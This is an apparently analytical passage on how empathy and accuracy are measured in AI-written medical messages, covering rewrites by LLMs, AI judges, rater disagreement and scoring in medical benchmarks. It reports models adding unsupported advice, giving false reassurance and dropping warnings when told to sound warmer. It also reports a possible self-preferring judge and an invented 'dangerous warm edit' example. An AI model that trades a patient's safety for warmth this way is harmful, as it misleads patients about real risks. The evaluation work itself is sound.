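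Gemini's lead is less certain because Gemini also checked the edits and may have been less likely to flag errors in its own phrasing. It also flagged some errors wrongly. Two machine learning researchers reviewed the facts it had flagged in Llama's edits and confirmed 139 of 191 losses and 219 of 262 additions. By those counts, Llama's edits lost about 15% of the original facts, and about 18% of the facts in its edited replies were unsupported. The researchers reviewed only flagged facts, so these estimates leave out any errors that the check missed.

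Two urologists also read Llama's edits without seeing the program's results. They found possible fabrications or inaccuracies in 32 of the 163, about one in five. The most common problem, in 13 replies, was a recommendation for follow-up that the physician had not made. Seven replies contained speculation, four contained clinical inaccuracies, four gave unnecessary advice, two caused needless alarm and two gave false reassurance. These categories cover additions and distortions, so they are little help in identifying which medical facts the edits left out. Editing also sometimes made a reply less empathetic by removing personal details, such as a reference to an earlier conversation.

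The models expanded short replies the most. When the physician had written fewer than 200 characters, the edited versions contained on average 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts as the originals. Asking for more empathy also led to additions. When Luo and colleagues asked Gemini for "high" and then "extreme" empathy, the share of its facts that the original supported fell from 91% to 80% and then 78%, while the share of original facts it kept stayed about the same.

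In the Nature study, GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 replies to make them warmer, and the researchers compared a random sample of only 50 with the originals. If GPT-4o added or dropped facts, as the other models did, training on its rewrites may have made the five models less accurate as well as warmer.

Luo and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy with stricter instructions. They told the model not to add facts, advice or follow-up suggestions, to avoid false reassurance and to keep the reply about the same length. On 14 questions that needed no information from the patient's record, Gemini then kept 99% of the original facts, up from 95%, and the original supported 93% of the facts in its edits, up from 89%. Across all 163 messages, AI judges still rated the strictly edited replies more empathetic than the physicians' originals in at least 90% of comparisons. Fourteen questions is a small sample,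 but the result suggests that much of the lost accuracy comes from giving the model too much freedom.

### A safe edit and a dangerous one

In an invented example of what such a check can catch, a patient is starting apixaban, a blood thinner that makes bleeding inside the skull more likely after a blow to the head.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Take one 5 mg apixaban tablet twice a day. If you hit your head, go to the emergency department straight away, even if you feel well. |
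| Safe warm edit | Starting a new medicine can be a lot to take in, and it's natural to feel unsure. Take one 5 mg apixaban tablet twice a day. If you hit your head, go to the emergency department straight away, even if you feel well. |
| Dangerous warm edit | Starting a new medicine can be a lot to take in, and you're doing really well. Take one 5 mg apixaban tablet twice a day. Try not to worry if you bump your head, but if you feel unwell afterwards, it's a good idea to get checked. |

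The plain instruction contains five facts: which tablet to take, how often to take it, where to go after a head injury, how soon to go, and that feeling well is no reason to wait. The safe edit keeps all five and adds a sentence that acknowledges the patient's likely feelings without mentioning the risk.

The dangerous edit keeps only the two facts about the tablet, so its recall is 2/5, or 40%. Its precision could still be perfect. The original instruction to go to hospital applies to everyone who hits their head, including people who feel unwell, so a program could count the new advice as supported. A program that ignores expressions of sympathy might also skip "Try not to worry", although those words could persuade someone to stay at home while a bleed gets worse.

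An edit that dropped only "even if you feel well" would have a recall of 80%, about the average for three of the four models that Luo and colleagues tested. Leaving out that phrase could endanger some patients' lives, whereas leaving out a general remark about tablets might not. A checker therefore has to look at which facts are missing as well as how many.

### Rephrased answers and revised drafts

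Measuring the overall similarity of two texts is an even weaker safeguard. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rephrase expert answers to medical questions. They instructed the models to use simpler language and a supportive tone without changing the meaning or adding information.

To check whether the meaning had changed, a program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The highest possible similarity score is 1. The best rephrased answers averaged 0.92 on questions from US government health websites and 0.93 on questions from an online consultation service. But Barone and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss a wrong dose or an omission. The dangerous edit about apixaban might score well because it covers the same medicine and the same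 kind of accident.

Medical experts rated the rephrased answers as less accurate than the similarity scores would suggest. On the consultation questions, they gave the physicians' answers 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy, while the rephrased answers from each of four models averaged 3.0. Patients rated the rephrased answers slightly higher than the physicians' for emotional tone.

The panel behind the large fall in accuracy seems to have been tiny and completely divided over whether rephrasing had spoiled the answers. The standard deviation for each model was 2.83, and two experts would produce exactly the reported figures if one gave a score of 5 and the other a score of 1. On the government health questions, rephrased answers scored between 4.0 and 5.0 for accuracy. The models had simplified the language as well as warming it, so either change could have caused any real loss.

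In the intensive care study, GPT-5 drafts that physicians had revised scored highest for both medical validity and empathy. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports that health professionals gave them a median of 4.0 out of 5 for validity, compared with 3.7 for explanations by physicians alone and 3.5 for the unrevised drafts. Fifteen people who did not work in healthcare also found the revised drafts the most empathetic.

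Raters tended to give higher validity scores to explanations they found more empathetic, regardless of who wrote them. This is the opposite of a trade-off between warmth and accuracy, but it could be a halo effect, because the same people gave both scores and nobody checked the facts separately. The validity scores were also unreliable. Only about 12% of the variation in individual scores reflected consistent differences between the texts, and none of the raters was a certified intensive care specialist.

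The revised drafts also had the advantage of a second author. The researchers did not include explanations that one physician drafted and another revised, so a careful second reading may have improved the text as much as the AI's draft did.

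## Whose ratings should count

In the intensive care study, health professionals and people outside healthcare agreed that the revised drafts were the most empathetic. Other groups of raters have disagreed, sometimes so sharply that the choice of raters determined whether the chatbot or the doctor scored higher. A hospital testing an AI writing tool could have the texts rated by patients, clinicians or an AI judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human raters. It also has to decide whether to tell human raters who wrote each text, because they can score the same words differently depending on the stated source.

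### Patients and clinicians

In *Patient Perceptions of Empathy in Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses* (2025), Chen, Chauhan and colleagues asked 45 current and former cancer patients to rate the empathy of replies to cancer questions from 1 to 5. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote the others. Cancer physicians had already rated the human replies and those from the older version of Claude for a 2024 study, so the patients' ratings of those replies can be compared with the physicians' ratings. Each average covers 100 replies.

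| Author of the replies | Patients' average | Physicians' average | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.01 | 2.24 | 100 |
| Claude 1 | 3.35 | 3.51 | 192 |
| Claude 2 | 3.72 | not rated | 152 |
| Claude 2, prompted in steps | 4.11 | not rated | 187 |

Patient raters and physician raters both scored Claude 1 about 1.3 points higher than the physicians it was compared with, though patients gave both sources slightly lower scores. Either group's ratings would have been enough to show which source seemed more caring on average.

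The groups could have similar averages and still disagree about individual replies. Suppose patients gave two replies scores of 4 and 2, and physicians gave the same replies 2 and 4. Both groups would average 3 but disagree about which reply was kinder. A hospital that wants to find and rewrite its coldest messages needs raters who agree with patients about individual messages.

Length had a modest effect on the patients' ratings. Among Claude 1's replies, each extra word was associated with a rating 0.005 points higher, and word count explained 13% of the variation. At that rate, the 93 extra words in Claude 1's average reply would account for about 0.5 points of its lead. Word count had no detectable effect on patients' ratings of the physicians' replies, although the specialists in the 2024 study tended to rate longer ones as more empathetic. Claude 2 also scored higher than Claude 1,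 although its replies averaged 40 fewer words.

The highest scores went to replies that Claude 2 wrote in steps. The researchers told it to find words that showed the patient's emotion, then write a reply high in emotional and cognitive empathy. They defined those terms for Claude in almost the same words as for the raters, so Claude in effect had the scoring criteria. The result shows how easily a developer who knows the criteria can raise a score, but not whether the replies were also more accurate.

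These raters had experience of cancer but were still proxies. They were also an unusual group of patients. Of the 45, 71% were at least 65, 76% were men, 89% were white and 64% reported an income above $100,000. They were told that some replies might come from chatbots, but not which ones.

Richter and colleagues report that patients in the German study by Armbruster and colleagues reached a similar verdict, giving ChatGPT an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians 2.70. But in Bai and colleagues' study of Chinese cancer consultations, patients found the physicians' replies about treatment decisions more empathetic, while oncologists favoured GPT-4's. Using the oncologists' ratings in place of the patients' would have reversed the result for those replies.

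The oncologists may have given credit for sympathetic sentences that many doctors leave out, while the patients may have cared more about whether a reply took their illness into account. The study can't confirm this because nobody asked the raters to explain their scores.

### When patients like what experts reject

Barone and colleagues also compared experts' ratings with patients' ratings. Besides having models rephrase physicians' answers, they had models write their own, with and without an "empathy prompt". The table shows average ratings out of 5 for answers to questions from an online consultation service.

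| Author of the answers | Accuracy (experts) | Trust (patients) | Emotional tone (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 5.0 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 5.0 | 4.65 | 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, empathy prompt | 1.5 | 4.75 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 4.5 | 4.70 | 4.75 |
| GPT-5, empathy prompt | 3.5 | 4.85 | 4.88 |

If the experts were right, the empathy prompt made Claude's answers much less accurate, yet patients trusted them slightly more. Experts and patients also disagreed about style. Experts gave Claude's ordinary answers 1.0 for stylistic appropriateness, the lowest possible score, while patients found the same answers a little more supportive in tone than the physicians' answers.

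Patients rated the official answers to questions from US government health websites much lower than experts did. The experts gave these answers 5.0 for accuracy, style and precision. The patients gave them 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for ease of understanding and 2.3 for emotional tone.

The expert scores are too weak to support much of this argument, since they seem to come from the same tiny panel as those for the rephrased answers. The expert assessment is described as "simulated" in one passage of the paper, although other passages describe medical professionals filling in a form. One result, an average of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 2.83, is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The empathy prompt printed in the paper also specifies simple words and short sentences, not sympathy, so patients may have given higher ratings for clarity.

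Some evidence suggests that patients' impressions follow quality more closely. *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists* reports a correlation of 0.81 between patients' average empathy ratings and the same replies' average quality ratings. But ChatGPT's replies scored much higher for quality than the dentists'. If they also scored higher for empathy, the gap between the two sets of replies could by itself produce a strong correlation, even if patients could not tell a good ChatGPT reply from a bad one.

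### How an AI judge scores empathy

An AI judge receives a text, a description of the quality to score and instructions on how to answer. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used AI judges to score medical explanations in *The Biased Oracle*. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches telling imaginary patients that they had obesity, heart disease, Alzheimer's disease or pancreatic cancer. The 156 prompts varied the patient's age, sex, education and region of origin. Both models then scored the speeches each had written.

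The prompt for affective empathy told the judge to read the original request and the speech, then choose a score:

- 1 (low): the speech shows little or no emotional resonance with the patient.
- 2 (moderate): it acknowledges the patient's feelings but only partly shares or validates them.
- 3 (high): it shares and validates those feelings, with warmth and understanding.

The judge had to return a score and a one-sentence reason. A separate prompt covered cognitive empathy, with the top score for a speech that reflected the patient's situation with insight and precision. A program then collected the scores. The reasons help people spot odd scores, but a model's explanation, like a person's, may not reveal what influenced its score.

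To find out whether such scores are any good, researchers compare them with human ones. A common measure is weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between paired ratings) ÷ (average squared difference if the ratings were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an AI judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every pair differs by one point, so the average squared difference is 1. Pairing the same scores at random gives an average squared difference of 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because the judge puts the replies in the same order with the same gaps between them. Kappa is lower because it also reflects the judge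 scoring every reply one point higher.

### How closely AI judges match people

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 200 non-medical text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three language models, three communication experts and paid online workers without that expertise answered the same 21 questions about the conversations. The questions came from four existing or new sets of criteria. The main analysis used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

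The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and the AI judge's, and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the online workers'. Comparing the 0.60 with the 0.58 slightly favors the judge, because the median of three experts' ratings is steadier than one expert's. But the judge's ratings were clearly closer to the experts' than the workers' were.

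The judge's performance varied widely from question to question, as this selection of kappas shows.

| What raters judged | Between pairs of experts | Experts and AI judge | Experts and online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional support | 0.59 to 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
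| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The AI judge did best on behaviour that shows clearly in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. It did much worse on the single question about empathy, which resembles the single-item ratings in most medical studies. Evaluators would therefore do better to ask an AI judge several specific questions than to ask how empathetic a reply is.

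Its worst result was on dismissiveness, which could matter a lot in medicine. "Try not to worry" can comfort one patient but dismiss a real danger to another. The low kappa may exaggerate the problem, since kappa can be low when nearly all texts get the same rating, even if raters mostly agree. Still, a hospital could not rely on this result to catch replies that belittle a patient's symptoms.

People found dismissiveness hard to judge too. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings by treating the problem as something everyone has. Of four online workers, one agreed, one thought it validated the other person's emotions, one thought it showed understanding and one thought it encouraged them to say more. The workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

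Where the experts and online workers disagreed, the experts were not necessarily right, nor the workers careless. For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had sought support. On six questions about how the reply made them feel, such as whether they felt understood, the median kappa between the support seekers and the online workers was 0.33, compared with 0.11 between the support seekers and the experts.

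Kumar and colleagues warn that both the support-seekers and the workers may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make the two groups seem to agree. Even if they did, the experts' ratings remain a poor guide to what these recipients reported. An AI judge that agrees closely with experts could share this weakness, because it applies the experts' criteria, which may differ from the recipients'.

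### Whether AI judges have favourite styles

In the study of medical speeches, GPT-4o and Claude often disagreed as judges. Their scores had a correlation below 0.5, and GPT-4o rated affective empathy about 0.3 points higher on a scale only two points wide. The choice of judge also changed which speeches were rated most empathetic. For cognitive empathy, nearly every group of speeches averaged between 2.8 and 3.0, which left little room to distinguish good speeches from better ones.

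Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overrates its own writing. They report that both GPT-4o and Claude scored GPT-4o's speeches above Claude's, as we would expect if those speeches really were warmer.

Their comparison with human raters is more useful but doesn't settle the matter. GPT-4o gave its own speeches significantly higher scores than people did, for both kinds of empathy. Claude's scores for the same speeches did not differ significantly from the human ones. Yet GPT-4o was also more generous than Claude when it scored Claude's speeches, so it may simply be a lenient judge. To separate leniency from favouritism, researchers would need human ratings of both models' speeches:

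self-preference = (judge − humans, on its own text) − (judge − humans, on the other model's text)

If GPT-4o scored both its own speeches and Claude's 0.3 points above their average human ratings, its self-preference would be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The researchers could not do this calculation because they collected human ratings only for GPT-4o's speeches.

The human ratings were also few. They came from four members of the research team, who rated only speeches for patients with no more than a high school education. With so little data, the lack of a significant difference between Claude's ratings and the humans' is weak evidence that they agreed. The human raters found speeches addressed to African women less emotionally empathetic than those addressed to European women (p = 0.029), but neither AI judge's ratings showed this difference. It could be a real bias that the AI judges missed, or a chance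 result among several comparisons.

The criteria can matter more than the judge. Yao and colleagues also tested the models with EmotionQueen, a separate test of empathy, and averaged the scores from five GPT-4o judges. Both models scored about 1.1 out of 3 for recognising unstated emotions, although they had scored close to the maximum for cognitive empathy. The low score may reflect a test that didn't fit the task, because the imaginary patients had not said anything and so there were few hidden emotions to recognise. Using five judges doesn't solve this problem, since copies of one model are likely to share the same biases.

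Yao and colleagues cite earlier work on AI evaluators that put style over substance, but nobody seems to have tested whether AI judges of medical empathy favour long or neatly formatted replies. A simple test would be to add sentences that offer neither comfort nor information, or turn a paragraph into bullet points, and see whether the score changes.

Until someone does this, AI judges' scores are least convincing when they compare a model's polished prose with a doctor's brief note. For example, AI judges may have preferred the edited replies for men who had had prostate surgery because the edits were kinder, or because the text resembled the judges' own. Both studies of AI judges used models that are now well behind the best available, so newer judges may behave differently and would need their own checks.

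### Why the same words score lower with an AI label

Human raters' beliefs about the author can also influence their ratings. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which readers rated the same AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when the replies were labeled as human-written.

One explanation comes from Perry's argument that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. A sympathetic sentence is evidence that the writer cares only if the writer would be less likely to write it without caring. Suppose a doctor adds a personal line to 60% of her messages to patients she is worried about and 10% of her other messages. A patient who receives such a line can multiply the odds that the doctor is worried about them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A program that adds a personal line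 to every message gives the patient no such evidence, because the ratio is 1/1.

Other explanations are possible. A patient may expect a machine's advice to be worse, or may dislike that no one is responsible for it. The same article describes a philosophical analysis by Kreitmair, which distinguishes empathic wording from the mutual recognition and responsibilities of a clinical relationship. Naming a clinician who will answer for the message might help if the problem is responsibility, but would help less if patients mainly want to know that someone has felt for them.

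In the four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people rated AI's expressions of empathy more highly but tended to choose a human when asked whose empathy they wanted to receive. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says the AI's responses also made people feel more heard, cared for and validated. Even responses from trained crisis workers usually scored lower than the AI's. Frequent AI users were no more willing to choose AI, though some participants did prefer it.

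The role of effort is more complicated than Perry's argument suggests. Participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's responses than into the human ones, and they found responses that seemed to take more effort more empathetic. This link was stronger for human responses, so the gap in perceived empathy between humans and AI was much smaller when both seemed to have put in a lot of effort. Wenger says it is unclear whether participants believed the AI had made an effort or answered as if the AI were human. They may have been judging how carefully the text was worded rather than how much effort went into writing it.

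The choices and the ratings don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone can think a greeting card is better written than a friend's note and still prefer the note. Ratings measure how people judge the text, but their choices also depend on what they want from the person behind it. Cameron suggests that people may accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows them well, as a patient's own doctor sometimes does, unlike a stranger on a forum.

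But these were forced choices between a human and an AI, and many patients don't have both options. Someone with a worrying test result at midnight may have to choose between an AI's explanation now and a doctor's on Monday. People may also use a tool they don't fully trust. In a survey of 2,587 people seeking care at 13 Chinese institutions, 61.7% were willing to try AI services for traditional Chinese medicine, but only 43.5% trusted their diagnoses. A hospital can't use empathy ratings, or trust alone, to predict what patients will choose.

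### What disclosure means for blinded tests

Blinded scores may be too high if a hospital tells patients that AI helped write their messages, but the size of the difference varies. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, truthful labels reduced GPT-4's lead by 0.45 points. The drop appears smaller for the forum replies in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, where AI's lead was 1.07 points when readers believed physicians had written everything and 0.72 when the labels were true.

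A chatbot with a large lead can therefore keep much of it after disclosure. But a loss of about 0.35 to 0.45 points would erase a narrow lead, and several comparisons in clinics have found narrow leads or none. At the eye clinic in Split, GPT-5's instructions were behind the doctors' in a blinded test, and labeling them as AI-written might have widened the gap. These estimates come from people reading about other people's problems, so the loss could be larger or smaller for patients reading about their own health.

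Most label experiments compare text attributed to a machine with text attributed to a person. A hospital is more likely to send a message that AI drafted and a named doctor checked, and patients might judge such a message quite differently. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a randomised survey experiment in the United States that came closer to this situation. When physicians' profiles said that they used AI to help with diagnosis, people reported less trust and less intention to seek help. The result shows that even a supporting role for AI can put people off, although the experiment concerned help with diagnosis rather than wording.

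This is a reason to study how labels affect patients' ratings, but it doesn't justify hiding AI's role from them. Hospitals could test the same message twice, once blinded and once with the exact notice patients will see, such as one saying that AI drafted it and their doctor reviewed it. Comparing the results would show how much of the message's appeal comes from its wording and how much depends on who patients think wrote it.

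### What each rater is fit to judge

Patients are the best judges of whether a message makes them feel respected. If a patient finds a message cold, an expert can't prove them wrong by pointing to an apology in the first line. The ideal rater is the patient who asked the question and will be affected by the answer. When that isn't practical, people with the same illness are a reasonable substitute if the panel resembles the patients who will receive the messages. But many patients can't tell whether a dose is right or a warning is missing, so their trust in a message doesn't measure its accuracy.

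Clinicians can judge medical correctness better than patients can, but one clinician is rarely enough, as the Hannover doctors' disagreements about errors showed. Several clinicians should check the same text independently and resolve any disagreements using guidelines and the patient's record. Their ratings of its empathy can help train staff but should not replace patients' ratings.

AI judges are most useful for applying the same criteria to more messages than people could read. A hospital could use one to check thousands of replies after a software update and pass unusual ones to a person. A constant bias, such as scoring every message 0.3 points too high, cancels out when the hospital compares average scores before and after the update. A bias toward a particular style does not cancel out if the update changes the style. The hospital would therefore need to compare a sample of the judge's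 scores with patients' ratings after each major change, and to choose a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the messages.

Averaging experts' and patients' scores would hide the replies that need the most attention. Experts rated the accuracy of Claude's answers with the empathy prompt at 1.5, while patients rated their trust in them at 4.75. If the experts were right, patients trusted answers that were wrong, but the average of about 3.1 would make those answers look mediocre but harmless.

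## How to score style and accuracy separately

An evaluation that separates patients' ratings from clinicians' checks still needs a rule for choosing between replies when the two disagree. The scoring in medical AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for comparing models) includes such rules, many of which let high scores elsewhere offset a dangerous mistake.

### How medical benchmarks score a reply

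OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each one.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain the scoring and adapt 79 of the conversations for Japan. Each criterion describes something that a reply should or should not contain. An AI judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and each of these adds or subtracts points. The points range from −10 to +10, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The score for one conversation is:

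score = (points for all the criteria met, including penalties) ÷ (highest possible total of positive points)

Points earned elsewhere can offset a serious error. Suppose a rubric offers 30 positive points and deducts 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. A reply that earns 27 points but recommends such a dose scores 19/30, or 63%. A reply that earns 18 points and contains no errors scores 60%.

Each HealthBench criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines communication quality as information that is clear, well structured, suitably technical and easy to understand. The definition doesn't mention warmth, so a high communication score is not evidence of perceived empathy. Communication quality also counts for little in the total score. In the Japanese version,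 75 of the 1,021 categorised criteria concern communication, and 743 concern accuracy or completeness.

These categories let researchers score communication and accuracy separately, and the results can differ a lot. Of the 18 models that Hisada and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna came first for communication and fifth for accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first for accuracy and sixth for communication. These rankings are imprecise because there were only 75 communication criteria, but a single total score would have hidden the difference.

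HealthBench Professional, a successor built from clinicians' conversations with chatbots, adds up points the same way. It has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) classifies 150 of these criteria as non-clinical, such as those about formatting or asking for context.

The total also depends on how the criteria are written. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional give full points for doing "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split these into separate items, divided the points among them and graded the same replies again. Scores fell by 8 to 16 percentage points in the affected conversations, but the ranking of six models did not change. A hospital can use such a benchmark to compare models, but would struggle to justify a rule that any model scoring above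 60% is safe.

Physicians' rubrics can contain mistakes too. Hisada and colleagues found one rubric that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and another that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication.

### What patients' rating forms measure

Patients and carers need a different rating form, because they can't check most medical facts. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20 qualities from earlier rating frameworks. They removed those that need medical expertise to judge, including agreement with clinical guidelines and potential for harm, and merged others that overlapped. One of the eight that remained was accuracy, defined as "perceived correctness", so a high score on that item shows only that readers believed a reply.

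The researchers then asked 191 caregivers in the United States to rate GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. The answers came in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Before reading them, nearly half of the caregivers rated empathy and warmth as low or very low in importance. But each extra point they gave an answer for empathy was associated with 48% higher odds of a higher satisfaction rating, after adjustment for the other seven qualities. The figure was 81% for perceived accuracy and 153% for usefulness. The same people gave all the ratings, so a halo effect could have strengthened these links.

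Caregivers agreed less about empathy than about any other quality. In their comments, 118 praised a warm or natural tone, 77 complained of coldness and 37 found an answer too empathetic. One caregiver said that AI sympathy "makes me distrust the information". The average empathy rating of 3.77 out of 5 does not show this split. An evaluation should report both the average and the number of readers who disliked the tone, because a hospital could offer those readers a plainer version.

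Patients can also help decide which questions belong on a form. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for conversations about mental health, had a ten-person panel that included clinicians, researchers, AI developers and people with experience as patients. The panel first had to define what a useful benchmark should measure.

### Why an average can pick the wrong reply

Averaging separate scores for accuracy and empathy brings back the original problem. In this invented example, clinicians scored two replies for accuracy and patients scored them for empathy.

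| | Accuracy | Empathy | Average | Accuracy of at least 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | No |
| Reply Y | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | Yes |

The average picks X, although clinicians thought it inaccurate. A minimum accuracy score of 4 rules X out and picks Y.

Giving accuracy more weight helps, but empathy can still make up for errors. If accuracy has a weight of w and empathy has the rest, X scores 2w + 5(1 − w) and Y scores 4w + 2(1 − w), so Y wins when w is above 0.6. But at a weight of 0.7, a third reply with 3 for accuracy and 5 for empathy would score 3.6 and beat Y's 3.4. A heavier weight only raises the amount of empathy needed to make up for an error, whereas with a minimum accuracy score, no amount of empathy can make up for falling below it.

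Style still matters when replies must meet a minimum accuracy score. An evaluator can discard the replies that fall below it and then choose the remaining reply that patients find kindest. If no reply passes, a clinician should write a new one.

An accuracy score can hide a fatal error by averaging it with correct facts. A clinician might give 4 out of 5 to a reply that gets nine facts right and one dose badly wrong. Some evaluations therefore treat certain errors as disqualifying. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 92 lung cancer questions and sorted unsafe content into four levels, from irrelevant but harmless remarks to catastrophic errors. Any catastrophic error fails the answer, however complete the rest is.

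*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) scores answers from 0 to 2 on seven qualities, combines the scores into a weighted total, and records critical failures separately. Medical safety has a weight of 0.167, so an answer that scored 0 for safety and 2 for everything else would still total about 1.67 out of 2. The separate record of critical failures keeps such an answer from looking excellent.

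Evaluators should also record omissions, because a polite, cautious reply may contain nothing false and still leave out what the patient needs. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from missing information from 0 to 4 and, separately, harm from wrong statements from 0 to 3. *VERA-MH* (2026), a rubric for mental health chatbots, rates failing to give someone in danger any crisis resources as having a high potential for harm, but rates giving resources in an overwhelming way as suboptimal but less dangerous.

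With a pass mark, a reply that just fails may be no worse than one that just passes, and a single mistaken flag can fail a good answer, so more than one clinician should check borderline cases. A list of specific errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing emergency warning, is easier to apply consistently than a cut-off on a five-point scale.

Suppose a chatbot passes the accuracy check on 60 of 100 questions, mostly easy ones, and doctors pass on 90, including the hard ones. The average empathy of each system's passing replies would then be based on a different set of questions. It would be fairer to report both pass rates and compare empathy only on questions where both passed.

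### When the accuracy check misses the error

A minimum accuracy score protects patients only if the accuracy check finds the errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on three medical benchmarks, including 500 HealthBench questions. They had a model add one error to each of a set of AI replies without changing anything else. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed emergencies and invented evidence. An AI judge then scored the original and altered replies using the benchmarks' own criteria.

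The most common result was a tie. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score. Someone who always chose the higher-scoring HealthBench reply and tossed a coin for ties would choose the original about 60% of the time. On HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per conversation, they would do little better than chance.

Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 pairs of replies, and in 80% of their assessments they judged that the planted error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly that wrong doses were serious, but the rubrics were especially poor at detecting them. Physicians write the criteria before they see a reply, so they can't list every wrong number it might contain.

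Farrow and colleagues also split replies into separate claims and checked each one against search results. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, this method caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct. Such a tool could show clinicians which claims to check, but it can't yet replace their review.

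### Adjusting preferences for style

Another approach starts from people's overall preferences and estimates how much of a model's success comes from style. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows visitors two models' replies to the same question and asks which is better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula that turns these votes into rankings:

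P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·(zA − zB))

- P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter prefers model A's reply.
- βA and βB are the strengths of the two models after adjustment for style.
- zA and zB measure the style of the two replies, for example their length.
- γ is the effect of that style feature on votes. With several features, each has its own γ, and the formula adds up their effects.
- σ turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so σ(0) is 50%.

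A computer finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the votes. The researchers measured style by length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. They divided each difference between two replies by the replies' total, because 20 extra words matter more in a short reply. The difference between 20 and 40 words becomes 20/60, or 0.33, while that between 500 and 520 becomes 20/1,020, or 0.02.

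Suppose model A wins 70% of its votes against model B. The log-odds, which is the number inside the brackets of σ, is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Suppose also that A's replies are always three times as long as B's, which makes the length difference (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and that γ, estimated from votes across the whole site, is 1.8. Style then contributes 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.90 to the log-odds. Subtracting this leaves 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05, and σ(−0.05) is about 49%, so the formula predicts that voters would be almost evenly split if the two models wrote replies of equal length.

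On the real site, length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added emojis and emotional tone to the formula. Arena reports that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the rankings once the formula included tone. These votes covered all kinds of questions, so the effect on medical replies could be larger or smaller.

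The adjustment can also remove credit for style that helps patients. In the Bangalore study, a sentence or two about why antibiotics would not help made sound advice much more acceptable. Adjusting for length would partly discount those sentences as padding. It can also take away credit for medical content, since a reply that lists three warning symptoms is longer than one that lists none. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that length may be related to quality in ways their analysis can't separate.

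The adjusted score still reflects everything voters respond to apart from the listed style features, including jokes, confidence and any unmeasured warmth, so it doesn't measure accuracy either. A wrong dose that voters don't notice affects neither the original win rate nor the adjusted one.

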